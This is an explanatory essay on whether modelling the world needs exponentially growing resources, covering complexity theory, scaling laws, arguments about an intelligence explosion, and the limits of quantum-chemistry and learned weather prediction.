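# Does modelling the world require exponentially growing resources, and can scaling keep pace on the way to general AI?

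## What does it mean to say that modelling the world needs exponentially growing resources?

A world model is whatever an AI system uses to predict how its surroundings will change, including in response to its own actions. Some writers argue that the resources such a model needs grow exponentially with the difficulty of what it has to predict. On this view, progress from building larger AI systems will stall before it produces general AI, roughly meaning a system that matches people across most cognitive work (definitions differ). Others answer that the theorems behind this argument concern extreme cases, or that the resource demands are steep but can still be met. Much of the disagreement arises because people use "exponentially" to mean several different things.

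### World models and their price

A pedestrian waiting at a kerb uses a world model to judge that the approaching car will reach her in about four seconds and that the driver will probably brake if she steps out. She does not need to know anything about fuel injection. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, similarly says that models capture the properties that matter for a purpose. A mathematical model of the atmosphere, for example, captures what matters for a forecast.

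An AI example is robot-arm software that predicts what the camera will show once the gripper closes on a cup. A language model is a less obvious case. Its basic training rewards it only for predicting the next piece of text, but text describes many events and their consequences. A model continuing the sentence "she let go of the glass" does better if it has learned something about falling. Zhu suggests that such training may produce an implicit representation of the world.

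Researchers have not settled on one definition of a world model. *A Step Toward World Models* (2025), a survey of work on robotic manipulation, finds that definitions share a core of predicting future states and the effects of actions. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) defines a world model as a compressed model of how the physical world changes state, built with finite computing resources. If a world model leaves out detail by definition, we cannot infer the resources it needs from those needed to simulate every molecule.

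*General agents contain world models* (2025) proves, for a simplified setting where an agent sees the whole state of its environment, that any agent performing close enough to the best possible level on a varied enough set of goals must model that environment. Its behaviour must encode a predictive model, which an outsider could extract by watching which actions the agent picks for which goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their surroundings. Neither proof establishes how many resources the model requires.

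Modelling the world takes four kinds of resources, which are training examples, parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), training compute (the arithmetic used to adjust those numbers), and compute at use (the arithmetic the finished model performs each time it runs). These are not independent. For language models, as the blog post *Computational Complexity as an Intuition Pump for LLM Generality* points out, training compute is proportional to model size times dataset size, so increasing both tenfold takes a hundred times the compute.

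One resource can also replace another. To multiply any two ten-digit numbers, a machine that stored every answer in advance would need a table with about 10²⁰ entries, while a machine that used the method taught at school would need about a hundred small steps. Adding one digit to each number makes the table a hundred times larger but adds only 21 steps to the school method. The same task therefore needs exponentially growing resources with the table but not with the school method.

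### Exponential in what?

The resources needed to solve a problem grow exponentially if they multiply by a fixed factor each time the problem grows by one unit, as 2ⁿ does. They grow polynomially if they grow in proportion to a fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube.

| n | n³ | 2ⁿ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | about a thousand |
| 20 | 8,000 | about a million |
| 40 | 64,000 | about a trillion |

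At a billion steps per second, a computer finishes the bottom row in 64 microseconds with the cubic method and in about 18 minutes with the exponential one. At n = 80, the cubic method takes half a millisecond and the exponential method takes about 38 million years. Faster machines barely help the exponential method. A computer a thousand times as fast could solve problems ten times as large in the same time with the cubic method, but would add only about ten to n with the exponential method.

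Computer scientists usually call a method efficient if the resources it needs grow polynomially with the size of the problem, n, and inefficient if they grow exponentially. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, gives reasons for this, including that the classification hardly depends on the details of the machine. He also raises the obvious objection that a method taking 1.00000001ⁿ steps is exponential but would, at any practical size, be faster than a polynomial one taking n¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. He answers from experience that such methods rarely turn up, and that polynomial methods have mostly been usable and exponential ones mostly useless.

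In arguments about world models, n is sometimes the number of interacting parts in the system. If ten drivers at a junction can each go or wait, there are 1,024 possible combinations of their choices. With forty drivers there are about a trillion, and a model that treated every combination as a separate case would need an entry for each.

The answer to a question about a system can depend on far fewer independent variables than the system has parts. The air in a room has more molecules than anybody could list, yet a heating engineer can work with a few numbers, such as temperature and pressure. When there are many variables and nothing is known about how they combine, the number of examples needed to learn the relationship grows exponentially with the number of variables. Statisticians call this the curse of dimensionality.

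The resources needed also depend on the accuracy wanted. Suppose a learner has to sample every combination of d variables, each running from 0 to 1, at points a distance ε apart. That takes about (1/ε)ᵈ samples. With a spacing of 0.1, three variables need about 1,000 samples, four need 10,000 and five need 100,000, so the number of samples grows exponentially with the number of variables. If there are always three variables, halving the spacing raises the number of samples from 1,000 to 8,000, and each further halving multiplies it by eight again. This growth is polynomial in 1/ε, because the number of samples is the cube of 1/ε. A claim that the resources grow exponentially therefore has to specify whether the number of variables or the accuracy is increasing.

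Another variable is how far ahead one predicts. In weather forecasting, small errors in the starting measurements grow by roughly a fixed factor per day, so each extra day of forecast requires measurements that are more accurate by that factor. Errors in eclipse predictions grow much more slowly, so astronomers can compute eclipses centuries in advance. How far ahead one predicts is also different from the length of a task, which AI researchers measure in the hours a skilled person would need. A computer can calculate the date of an eclipse in the year 2300 in a moment, and a mathematician may spend months on a proof that involves no forecasting.

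### Hard problems and hard instances

Some problems seem to require exponentially growing resources, and the best-known of these are the NP-hard problems. NP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions can be checked quickly, meaning in polynomial time. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in NP, so a fast general method for solving it would give a fast method for all of them. Nobody has found such a method or proved that none exists, though Aaronson reports that essentially all theorists in the field assume that none does.

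The standard example is the travelling salesman problem, in which a salesman wants the shortest round trip through a list of cities. Ten cities allow 181,440 round trips, and twenty allow about 61 million billion. Checking every trip is infeasible for thousands of cities, but the essay *Complexity no Bar to AI* cites exact solutions for lists of up to 85,900 cities, and a tour of 1,904,711 places around the world that by 2007 was within 0.0474% of the shortest possible length.

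These facts are consistent because NP-hardness concerns the worst case. It applies to a method that must find the exact best route for every possible list of cities, including lists designed to be difficult. The typical case, meaning the kind people meet in practice, can be much easier because the distances between real cities follow the geometry of a map. Most salesmen will also accept a route that is a fraction of a percent longer than the best one.

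These successes do not mean that every list of 85,900 cities is easy, and not every hard problem can be dismissed as hard only in the worst case. Aaronson notes that most theorists also believe some NP problems are hard on average, and modern cryptography depends on their being right. He adds that nobody has a good definition of "the instances that normally arise". It is therefore an open question whether the predictions a world model has to make are more like finding a route on a road map or more like breaking a cipher.

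### One curve with two names

The confusion behind much of the debate involves no hard theorems at all. It comes from the power law, a relation in which one quantity varies as a fixed power of another. In the form that matters here,

cost = A × error⁻ᵏ

where A and k are constants. (Many of the curves that researchers fit also have a floor, a part of the error that no model could remove, and the law then covers only what lies above it.) Set A to 1 and k to 3. An error of 1 then costs 1, an error of one half costs 8, a quarter costs 64, and an eighth costs 512.

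The same growth in resources can be polynomial or exponential, depending on how progress is measured. Suppose the resources needed to reach a given error are A × (1/error)ᵏ, which is polynomial in 1/error. Starting from an error of 1, h halvings bring the error to 2⁻ʰ and the resources needed to A × (2ᵏ)ʰ, which is exponential in h. If k = 3, for example, each halving multiplies the resources needed by eight. Both descriptions are correct, and the right measure of progress depends on what the improvement is good for. If each halving brings the same benefit as the last, the resources needed grow exponentially with the benefit. If the benefit doubles with each halving, they grow only polynomially.

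The philosopher Toby Ord has used both descriptions, and both are fair. In Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), he classes the power laws for language models as polynomial, which is better than exponential, but with a power of about 20 for training compute, where computer scientists rarely see one above 3. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, he described the same law as needing a million times the compute, or roughly 2²⁰, for every halving of the error. Aaronson treats polynomials too steep to be practical as rare exceptions, but they are less unusual in AI.

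Some AI results follow a different curve, which is naturally described as exponential growth in resources. OpenAI published charts for o1, a model that works through a problem at length before answering, in which accuracy in competition mathematics rises in a straight line as compute increases by factors of ten. Each further percentage point therefore requires multiplying the compute by a fixed factor. The line cannot go on indefinitely, if only because accuracy cannot exceed 100%.

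Altman (2025), the head of OpenAI, made a general rule of this in his post *Three Observations*: the intelligence of a model roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. By this rule, the resources needed grow exponentially with intelligence. But intelligence has no agreed unit, and if one unit means one halving of the error, Altman's rule is the same power law. He argues that the economic value of each equal step in intelligence rises faster than exponentially, so he sees no reason for exponentially increasing investment to stop soon. Altman runs a company that depends on that investment, but he is right that steeply rising costs are not enough to conclude that the investment is a bad one.

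### What the pessimist has to show

None of this implies a ceiling on AI unless three claims are all true: the world is exponentially hard to model, learned models can't avoid that difficulty, and resources can't grow fast enough to keep up with it. The essay *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth* touches on all three. It argues that complex systems are unpredictable, that each equal gain in performance needs exponentially more training data, and that computing power and text will run short.

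The claim that modelling the world needs exponentially growing resources must specify which variable they grow with, and that variable must increase on the way to general AI. If the resources grow exponentially with the number of molecules, for example, that doesn't hinder a system that never has to track molecules.

The claim about learning is harder to make precise because it concerns methods, and the multiplication table showed how much the method can matter. The *Intuition Pump* post compares today's language models to an inefficient way of sorting lists. This method can sort a list of any length, so a sceptic who says some particular length is impossible will keep being proved wrong. But each time the list doubles in length, the method needs four times as much computation, while a good method needs only a little more than twice as much, so the inefficient method eventually becomes unaffordable.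 Whether the comparison is fair depends on how much a language model memorises, because a system that memorises needs more capacity for every new kind of task, while one that has learned a general procedure does not.

Progress can continue at a steady rate even if the resources it requires grow exponentially, provided the resources available grow exponentially too. Suppose each additional unit of difficulty doubles the resources needed, and the resources available double every year. Then the difficulty within reach goes up by one unit a year for as long as the yearly doubling continues. Pessimists therefore have to argue that the doubling will stop. Ord does so in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, where he wrote in February 2026 that the steady gains come from "exponentially increasing inputs" and that these cannot continue forever. A commenter on the *Intuition Pump* post similarly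 wonders whether the whole economy would have to start doubling every year to keep up.

Efficiency can double as well as spending. In *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, Lu (2026) treats the compute in scaling laws as a count of logical operations, which take fewer physical resources as hardware, algorithms and systems improve. On this reading, progress can continue while budgets grow more slowly, provided efficiency keeps doubling.

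The three claims also have to be about the same growth. A theorem about the number of interacting parts cannot be combined with a measurement of the resources needed to halve the error, or with a forecast of how much electricity data centres can buy, unless somebody shows how many parts, or how many halvings, general AI would require.

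## Why would hard problems limit how far AI can go?

Most arguments that hard problems will hold AI back began as replies to the idea of an "intelligence explosion", which goes further than general AI. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that a machine cleverer than any human could design better machines, and that such an explosion would unquestionably follow. Later writers called this the singularity. Sceptics replied that each machine might be so much harder to design than the last that progress would stall. They were mostly arguing about machines that improve themselves, and people could still build larger systems if self-improvement failed. But some of the sceptics' reasons, if sound, would apply to larger systems too.

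### Designing a better designer

In *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, the science-fiction writer Ramez Naam suggests that designing a mind might be like solving problems in computational chemistry. Chemists have trillions of times more computing power per dollar than they had in the 1950s, he writes, but they still cannot exactly model anything with more than a few electrons. They use approximations instead, and even with the fastest of these, the number of steps grows with the square of the system's size.

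Naam first published the argument in 2014, in a version that the pseudonymous writer Gwern quotes in *Complexity no Bar to AI*. He supposed that the work of designing a mind grows as N², where N is the mind's intelligence. An AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could then design a new AI only 70% as intelligent as itself. This figure assumes that a designer's output is proportional to its intelligence. If the team has an intelligence of 1, the AI can do 2 units of work, so the best mind it can design has N² = 2. N is then about 1.41, which is about 70% of 2. If the work grows as N³, the new AI's intelligence is about 1.26, or 63% of its designer's.

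Gwern objects that an AI could at least equal itself by copying its own software. The arithmetic also contains an error. The team has an intelligence of 1 and built a mind of intelligence 2, which takes 4 units of work, not 1. An AI twice as intelligent as the team should therefore manage 8 units, enough to build a mind of intelligence √8, or about 2.83. Naam dropped the 70% figure when he updated the post, and his new figures match the corrected calculation. The AI now designs a successor 40% more intelligent than itself, the successor designs one 19% more intelligent again, and the gains keep shrinking, adding up to a doubling of the first AI's intelligence.

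Other kinds of difficulty, put through the same sum, give the following levels of intelligence.

| Work needed grows as | First AI | Second | Third | Fourth | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | none |
| N² | 2 | 2.83 | 3.36 | 3.67 | 4 |
| N³ | 2 | 2.52 | 2.72 | 2.79 | 2.83 |
| 2ᴺ | 2 | 3 | 3.58 | 3.84 | 4 |

One of Naam's readers, Paul Baumbart, drew graphs of this kind, and Naam concluded that there is no takeoff unless the difficulty is linear or very nearly linear. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, the computer scientist Toby Walsh (2016) makes a similar point with a simpler calculation. A system that improves itself forever, but by half as much each time, never more than doubles its intelligence.

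The exponential row does no worse than the N² row because 2ᴺ and N² are equal at both 2 and 4, and the range is too short for the exponential to outgrow N². That changes once the designers get more hardware. In a follow-up post, which Gwern also quotes, Naam says that the graphs include hardware an AI designs for itself but leave out the general growth in computing power. If that growth lets every designer do a thousand times as much work, the ceiling rises from 4 to 4,000 when the work grows as N², from 2.83 to 89 when it grows as N³, and from 4 to only about 16 when it grows as 2ᴺ.

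With growing hardware, quadratic difficulty is hardly a limit, so Naam's argument depends on the difficulty being exponential. He thought this "not at all unlikely", since finding the exact best route for a travelling salesman and modelling quantum systems are both exponentially hard. But this is an analogy, and nobody has measured how the difficulty of designing a mind grows. In a friendly reply, *The singularity is still closer than it appears*, Hertling (2014) compares the question to Drake's equation for the number of alien civilisations, where nobody knows the individual factors with any precision.

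Naam gives one real case of a designer improving its own tools. Intel uses tens of thousands of people and probably millions of processor cores to design better processors, which then help to design the next generation. He points out that this loop never led to runaway growth, because the time between doublings stayed roughly constant. But a constant doubling time is still exponential growth, and under his N² model, a company would have doubled its performance once and then stalled. Intel and its suppliers kept adding money, staff and machines, which is roughly what the model leaves out.

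### What chess programs got for their computing power

Computer scientist Ed Felten wrote in January 2018, on the blog of Princeton's centre for technology policy (CITP), that the computing power available to chess programs had grown exponentially for more than thirty years, as had the efficiency of their algorithms. Over the same period, their Elo ratings rose in a remarkably straight line, by about 50 points a year. Chess officials also use Elo ratings for human players, and a player rated 100 points above an opponent can expect to score 64% of the points in their games.

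Felten then asked what would happen if designing intelligent machines were like chess, so that exponentially better input gave only linearly better output. The rate at which intelligence I improves would then be proportional to its own logarithm:

dI/dt = k log I

Under this equation, intelligence at time T grows roughly like T log T. The slope of T log T is log T + 1, and its logarithm is log T plus a much smaller term, so the two sides of the equation nearly agree for large T. Between T = 10 and T = 100, T log T rises twentyfold, compared with tenfold for a straight line through the origin and a factor of about 10²⁷ for something that doubles with every unit of T. Felten found it very plausible that machine design works this way, though he did not claim to know it, and he thought that people who predict an explosion should have to explain why it doesn't.

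Some of Felten's readers objected that a linear gain in Elo is really an exponential gain in quality. In Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018), he granted that anyone can turn a straight line into an exponential curve by changing the scale. He defended Elo as the natural scale because chess players adopted it long before this debate and the US Chess Federation divides players into classes that are each 200 points wide. That seems fair for chess, but it doesn't help much with machine design, which has no agreed scale. The step from chess to T log T therefore depends on a unit of intelligence that nobody has defined.

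The same pattern appears outside chess. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) argues that the predicted explosion rests on poorly supported assumptions about growth. According to a *Summary* of his paper, he cites Thompson and colleagues (2022), who found that exponential improvements in hardware brought linear gains in Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reservoirs. The best chips had about 33 million times as many transistors in 2022 as in 1972, and Thorstad concludes from the evidence that machine intelligence grew far less.

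This linear progress counts against an intelligence explosion, but it doesn't imply a ceiling. Chess programs kept gaining 50 rating points a year as long as people kept supplying exponentially more computing power and better algorithms. Felten expected them to level off soon for a separate reason, which is that nobody can play better than perfectly. He cited research by Ken Regan that puts perfect play at a rating of around 3600, and he thought the best program of the time might already be at about 3500. Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the strongest human player in history, peaked at about 2882. Programs therefore passed every human player long before they got near the ceiling, even though returns diminished throughout.

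### The trouble with looking ahead

Other writers argue that the limit comes from the world an intelligent system has to deal with. Kaj Sotala summarises three of them in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*. Anderson (2010) and Lawrence (2016) argue that extra intelligence brings only limited benefit past a certain point, because the environment is so complex that a more intelligent system would need exponentially more resources to evaluate everything that might happen. Martela (2016) adds that many kinds of prediction need exponentially more measurements the further ahead they look.

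Lawrence says that beyond some horizon more computing power doesn't help, because uncertainty swamps the forecast. He also makes a separate claim, easily confused with the first, that reducing the uncertainty in a model takes exponentially more computation. Enough computing power or a better method could still help if the obstacle is the amount of computation, but no computer can supply missing information.

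Either way, the advantage of a superhuman forecaster could be small. If errors in a system double every day, and a forecast becomes useless once its error has grown about a thousandfold, the forecast is good for about ten days. A forecaster whose measurements are a thousand times as accurate would reach the same size of error after about twenty days.

Sotala accepts that such limits are real but replies that their existence doesn't show that humans are anywhere near them. His 2016 preprint of the paper gives some evidence from the Good Judgment Project, a tournament in which volunteers estimated the probability of world events, such as whether Greece would leave the European Union by a given date. The best volunteers, called superforecasters, were more accurate when forecasting 300 days ahead than the other participants were at 100 days. Both groups had human brains, and much of the difference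 came from technique, such as breaking a question into the events that would have to happen for the answer to be yes. Their results would be hard to explain if forecasting three times as far ahead always took exponentially more resources.

The same preprint also describes a less encouraging result from an earlier study by Philip Tetlock, in which highly educated experts forecast distant political events no better than untrained newspaper readers did. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein attributed this to the environment rather than the experts. So it is possible to do better than the ordinary forecaster over months, but perhaps not much better over decades. AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* makes a similar distinction between tasks. Chaos theory (the study of systems in which uncertainty grows exponentially with time) proves that even an arbitrarily intelligent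 system would do badly at some tasks, but many others leave plenty of room to improve on human performance.

An agent can sometimes control a system it can't predict, though. If you balance a broom upright on your palm, you can't say which way it would fall in ten seconds, because that depends on tiny movements now, but you can keep it upright by watching it and moving your hand. Gwern answered an objection about chaotic systems in this way, quoting the physicist Freeman Dyson's paraphrase of the mathematician John von Neumann: "All processes that are unstable we shall control." A commenter on the forum version of *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* makes the same point about pinball, saying that an expert keeps the ball in the parts of the table where it remains manageable.

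Control replaces one long forecast with many short ones, which need few resources. The agent must be able to observe the process often enough and influence it strongly enough. Nobody can do that with a hurricane, but people can build stronger houses, which doesn't require a long forecast either. Answering a question like who will win an election in twenty years' time, however, does require one.

### Does a hard problem make a weak machine?

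*Complexity no Bar to AI* spells out the full argument, parts of which writers like Naam leave unstated. Gwern considers the argument valid but each of its premises questionable or false. It holds that most tasks that matter to an intelligent agent are NP-hard or similarly difficult, and that agents can solve only small instances of them. Even the best agent in the world would therefore solve only slightly larger instances than its rivals, and earn only slightly larger rewards. Those extra rewards would not amount to much, even in the long run, so AI would have little effect on the world.

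Calling most tasks NP-hard is misleading because the label describes the difficulty of finding the exact best answer every time, as in the travelling salesman problem. Gwern gives a counterexample from automated planning, where a program can translate its problem into a long list of conditions on true-or-false variables. Finding values that satisfy every condition is NP-hard, and n variables allow 2ⁿ combinations. Yet one planner solved a problem with nearly 20 million variables without ever having to undo a choice. Engineers can also change the task. For example, a warehouse robot that navigates badly does much better once somebody puts barcodes on the floor.

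Complexity theory is still a useful guide, since sorting a list is easy and simulating quantum systems is hard in practice as well as in theory. The relevant measure is how much computation a good enough answer takes in the cases people actually meet, and for some tasks this may still grow exponentially. Walsh grants that AI gets by on heuristics, or rules of thumb that usually work, but he argues that heuristics have limits too, and that even a superhuman intelligence will be unable to find approximate answers to some classes of problem. In the travelling salesman problem, for example, if the "distances" between cities can be any numbers and need not fit on a map, then even guaranteeing a trip at most a thousand times as long as the best one is NP-hard. This theorem is also about worst cases, so it supports Walsh only where real problems resemble the worst ones.

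Where a task is exponentially hard in practice, the best agent will solve only slightly larger problems than the others. Gwern points out that complexity classes leave out constant factors, and that better code and specialised chips can make a program faster by several orders of magnitude. He also notes that a powerful agent can acquire more computers. If the work grows as 2ⁿ, though, a millionfold increase in computing adds only about 20 to the largest n an agent can handle. That doubles n if it was 20, but raises it by only 2% if it was 1,000.

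The weakest claim is that small advantages bring small rewards. In 2016 the top chess program had a rating of 3358, 476 points above Carlsen's peak. By the Elo formula, it would take about 94% of the points against him. If we treat that as its chance of winning each game, as Gwern does, it would win a five-game match about 99.8% of the time. An investor who beats the market by one percentage point a year can end up with a fortune. Humans have 86 billion neurons, about 113 times as many as cats. Gwern doubts that each extra neuron added as much as the one before, but the difference has had enormous consequences for cats and every other species. An AI that gets slightly ahead has a further advantage, because its owner can run as many copies as the hardware allows.

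These examples mostly involve a competitor, and in a competition a narrow lead can be worth as much as a wide one. Other tasks have a threshold. A town that needs a month's warning of a flood gains very little from an AI that can predict floods eleven days ahead when human forecasters manage ten. For such tasks, every step of the pessimistic chain can hold, provided that the resources needed to predict further ahead really do grow exponentially and that there is no other way to solve the problem, such as building a dam.

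Even then, the conclusion is only that AI will not get far beyond people, so it could still catch up with them. Theorists assume that NP-hard problems have no fast general method, which they write as P ≠ NP, where P is the class of problems a computer can solve in polynomial time. Aaronson, quoted by Gwern, writes that P ≠ NP would limit every classical digital computer and plausibly the human brain too, so it gives no reason to expect machines to do worse than people. He adds that robots trying to defeat humanity wouldn't have to solve arbitrary NP problems quickly. They would only need better imperfect heuristics than the ones we got from evolution.

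People already predict their surroundings well enough to drive cars and do science, using brains that are presumably subject to the same theorems. Anyone claiming to prove that no practical machine could run a world model as good as a person's would have to explain how people manage. Finding such a model could still take vastly more resources than running it, as evolution had a very long time to search. The sceptics about the singularity didn't claim that machines could never match people. Naam wrote that he fully believed people could build digital minds, though he expected it to be harder than many projected, and Walsh predicted in 2016 that AI would surpass human intelligence in 30 or 40 years.

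## How hard is it to predict the physical world?

The sceptics about the singularity took many of their hard problems from physics and chemistry, where scientists often know what resources an exact prediction would need. Exact prediction of quantum systems, the weather and proteins seems to need exponentially growing resources, and sometimes no amount is enough. Yet people make useful predictions about all three every day by approximating or learning from past data.

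### Quantum systems

Describing fifty coins on a table takes fifty digits, one for each head or tail. Describing fifty quantum particles with two states each, such as electrons whose spins point up or down, takes far more, because the particles can be linked in ways that separate descriptions of each one leave out. An exact description needs a number, called an amplitude, for every combination of ups and downs, and n particles have 2ⁿ combinations.

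An exact description of the quantum state of 50 two-state particles generally requires about 10¹⁵ amplitudes. At 16 bytes each, they fill roughly 18 petabytes, or 18,000 one-terabyte drives. Each additional particle doubles the number of amplitudes, and 300 particles require more amplitudes than there are atoms in the observable universe.

Chemists often don't need to compute the amplitudes. In the 1960s Pierre Hohenberg and Walter Kohn proved that the lowest energy a system of electrons can have depends only on the electron density, which is the average number of electrons per unit volume at each point in space. The density is a function of three coordinates, no matter how many electrons there are. Density functional theory uses this fact, and the computation in its standard programs grows roughly as the cube of the number of electrons, so a molecule with twice as many electrons takes about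 eight times as much computation.

The proof shows that a formula for getting the energy from the density exists, but it doesn't supply one, so chemists use approximate formulas. These work well for many ordinary molecules and metals, but less well when the electrons' motions depend strongly on one another, as when a chemical bond is being pulled apart. The simplest ones predict that cobalt oxide conducts electricity like a metal, but it is an insulator. More sophisticated formulas fix some of these failures, but probably no fast formula fixes them all. Norbert Schuch and Frank Verstraete showed in 2009 that an exact formula that was quick to compute for every system would also give a fast method for solving every problem in NP.

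Learned interatomic models need even less computation. Researchers run density functional theory on many small arrangements of atoms, then train a neural network to predict the resulting energies and forces from the positions of each atom's neighbours. Each atom has a limited number of neighbours, so the computation grows only in proportion to the number of atoms. But the network inherits the errors of the theory that produced its training data. It can also miss long-range forces, and it may fail badly on arrangements unlike those it was trained on.

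The exact problem therefore remains as hard as Naam said, at least on ordinary computers. *Complexity no Bar to AI* suggests that a quantum computer with a few hundred quantum bits might run simulations that are intractable on ordinary computers. It would represent the amplitudes with its own quantum particles, so it would need roughly one quantum bit for each two-state particle it simulates.

### What better measurements buy

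Weather forecasters have a different problem, which is that their starting measurements are never exact. Suppose the errors double every 1.5 days. A starting error e then grows to e × 2^(t/1.5) after t days, and if a forecast becomes useless once its error reaches some size E, it lasts for

t = 1.5 × log₂(E/e)

days. Measurements that are ten times as accurate add 1.5 × log₂10 to this, or about 5 days. Another tenfold improvement adds another 5 days, so in principle forecasters could reach any lead time by measuring precisely enough.

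The real atmosphere is probably harder to predict. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that small-scale errors grow faster than large-scale ones and then spread to larger scales. Selz and Craig (2026), in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, ran a physics-based model fine enough to represent large storm clouds, starting from states that differed by a thousandth of the usual uncertainty. The variance between the forecasts grew about 100,000-fold in the first 12 hours. After two days, the growth had slowed to a doubling per day.

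Each improvement in the measurements then extends the forecast by less than the one before. If the first tenfold improvement added 5 days, the second 2.5, the third 1.25 and so on, all possible improvements together would add no more than 10 days. Even exponentially growing precision therefore can't extend forecasts beyond some lead time. Selz and Craig reserve the name "butterfly effect" for this stronger kind of chaos.

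Meteorologists usually put the limit on weather prediction at about two weeks. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace that figure to a 1966 report based on an early computer model, in which errors doubled every five days. They cite later experiments with better models that put the limit at about 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics. One study they cite estimates that cutting today's errors in a forecast's starting conditions tenfold would extend useful forecasts in the middle latitudes to about 15 days.

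Within this limit, forecasts have gained about one day of useful range per decade, by the usual rule of thumb. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, report that the average error in three-day temperature forecasts by NOAA, the American weather agency, fell from 5.8 degrees Fahrenheit in 1972 to 3.0 in 2017. They estimate that the agency's computing power grew by 51% a year, or about sixtyfold per decade. So each extra day of range came with roughly sixty times the computing power, along with better satellites and methods.

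Much of that computing power goes into finer grids. Physics-based models divide the atmosphere into boxes, and halving their width takes about eight times the computation. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) went from boxes 210 kilometres wide in 1979 to 9 kilometres in 2016, which by this rule takes nearly 13,000 times the computation. The computation needed grows polynomially with the fineness of the grid, even though computing power has grown exponentially with the range of the forecast.

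### Forecasting from past weather

Learned weather models use a neural network to predict the weather instead of solving the equations for how air moves. Developers usually train the network on about 40 years of data from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model. The network learns to take the state of the atmosphere at one moment and predict its state some hours later, often 6 or 24. Feeding each prediction back into the network produces a longer forecast.

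In 2023 Google DeepMind's GraphCast beat the leading physics-based system on 90% of 1,380 measures and produced a ten-day weather forecast in under a minute, according to AI World's *The forecasting problem AI has solved, and the one it hasn't* (2026). GenCast, a later Google DeepMind model, produces ensembles, which are sets of different forecasts that users can use to estimate probabilities. Its developers reported that it beat ECMWF's ensemble on 97% of 1,320 measures.

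Weather services now run such models. ECMWF put its learned model, AIFS, into operation in 2025, and *AICON* (2026) describes another operational global model. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) reports that learned models have outperformed the best physics-based ones in forecasts up to ten days ahead and that, once trained, they run 10,000 to 100,000 times faster. A speedup that large would take 22 to 28 years at the rate NOAA's computing power grew. But the speed comparison leaves out the computation for training and for the physics-based modelling that went into ERA5.

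Some meteorologists had doubted that forecasting from data alone could work. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier estimate that it would take 10³⁰ years of weather records. That estimate assumed forecasters would search the records for a day almost identical to today and predict whatever happened next. Such close matches almost never occur, because weather maps can differ in so many independent ways.

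The learned models needed only about 40 years of records because they don't look for matching days. Hassanzadeh and colleagues point out that a neural network learns a smooth rule connecting one state to the next, and can apply what it learned from a storm in one region to a similar storm elsewhere. The figure of 10³⁰ years applies to the method of matching days, which such a rule makes unnecessary, just as school arithmetic makes an enormous multiplication table unnecessary.

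Learned weather models still depend on future weather resembling past weather in some way. Hassanzadeh and colleagues cite studies in which learned models failed to forecast "gray swans", extreme events more severe than anything in their training data. Another study they cite finds that physics-based models forecast record-breaking extremes better than learned models do.

### The missing butterfly effect

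Learned models are accurate, but that gives little reason to doubt the two-week limit. Selz and Craig tested six of them by starting each from several almost identical states, and none reproduced the butterfly effect in a physically consistent way. Some models, including Huawei's Pangu-Weather, showed no rapid early growth in errors. If the real atmosphere behaved like that, good enough measurements could extend a forecast indefinitely. In other models, errors grew quickly, but as numerical noise not closely related to rainfall, where such growth should begin. For two of the models, the rapid growth disappeared when they ran on an ordinary processor instead of a graphics chip.

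Chen and colleagues examined four models designed to produce ensembles, including GenCast and ECMWF's AIFS-ENS. In all four, errors spread from smaller to larger scales, as they should, but the models poorly reproduced the rapid early growth at small scales. Both teams started their main tests from 26 June 2021, chosen for its strong storms over North America. Their forecasts covered the whole globe, but tests from other days would strengthen the finding.

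Hassanzadeh and colleagues trace the missing butterfly effect to what the training data leave out. They used a simplified mathematical system with 8 slow variables, representing large-scale weather, and 256 fast ones. Networks trained on only the slow variables, at widely spaced times, predicted them well and showed no butterfly effect. Networks trained on all the variables at short intervals showed something like it, and their predictions of the slow variables were about seven times worse. The coarse data left out the small, fast motions through which errors grow, but the networks still learned the average effect of those motions on everything else.

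They then compared four published versions of Pangu-Weather, which predict 24, 6, 3 or 1 hour ahead at each step. With shorter steps, errors grew in a way that resembled the butterfly effect, and the useful forecast range fell from 9.3 days to 2.0. This comparison is harder to interpret because the one-hour version has to run 24 times to cover a day, and its own errors accumulate. But in the simplified system, shorter steps made little difference to error growth unless the networks were also given the fast variables, so the number of steps probably doesn't fully explain the result.

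Vonich and Hakim's 2025 paper challenged the two-week limit. They ran GraphCast from a past date, compared its forecast with what happened, adjusted the starting state to reduce the error, and repeated this many times. Over 732 starting times in 2020, this cut the ten-day forecast error by an average of 86%. In a smaller set of runs, which used more precise arithmetic and fitted a longer period, the forecasts kept some skill for 33 days. This method can't make real forecasts, because it requires knowing the future, but it seemed to show that starting states good enough for a month-long forecast exist.

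The improved starting states helped much less in Pangu-Weather, where they reduced the error by at most 21%, on day four. This suggests that many of the adjustments were compensating for GraphCast's own flaws. Vonich and Hakim (2026), in *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, then adjusted GraphCast's parameters instead of the starting state. This cut the error over ten days by 76%, almost as much as the 79% from adjusting the starting state. They concluded that they could not tell how much of the improvement was genuine correction and how much was overfitting, and that this cast doubt on their earlier interpretation of the 30-day result.

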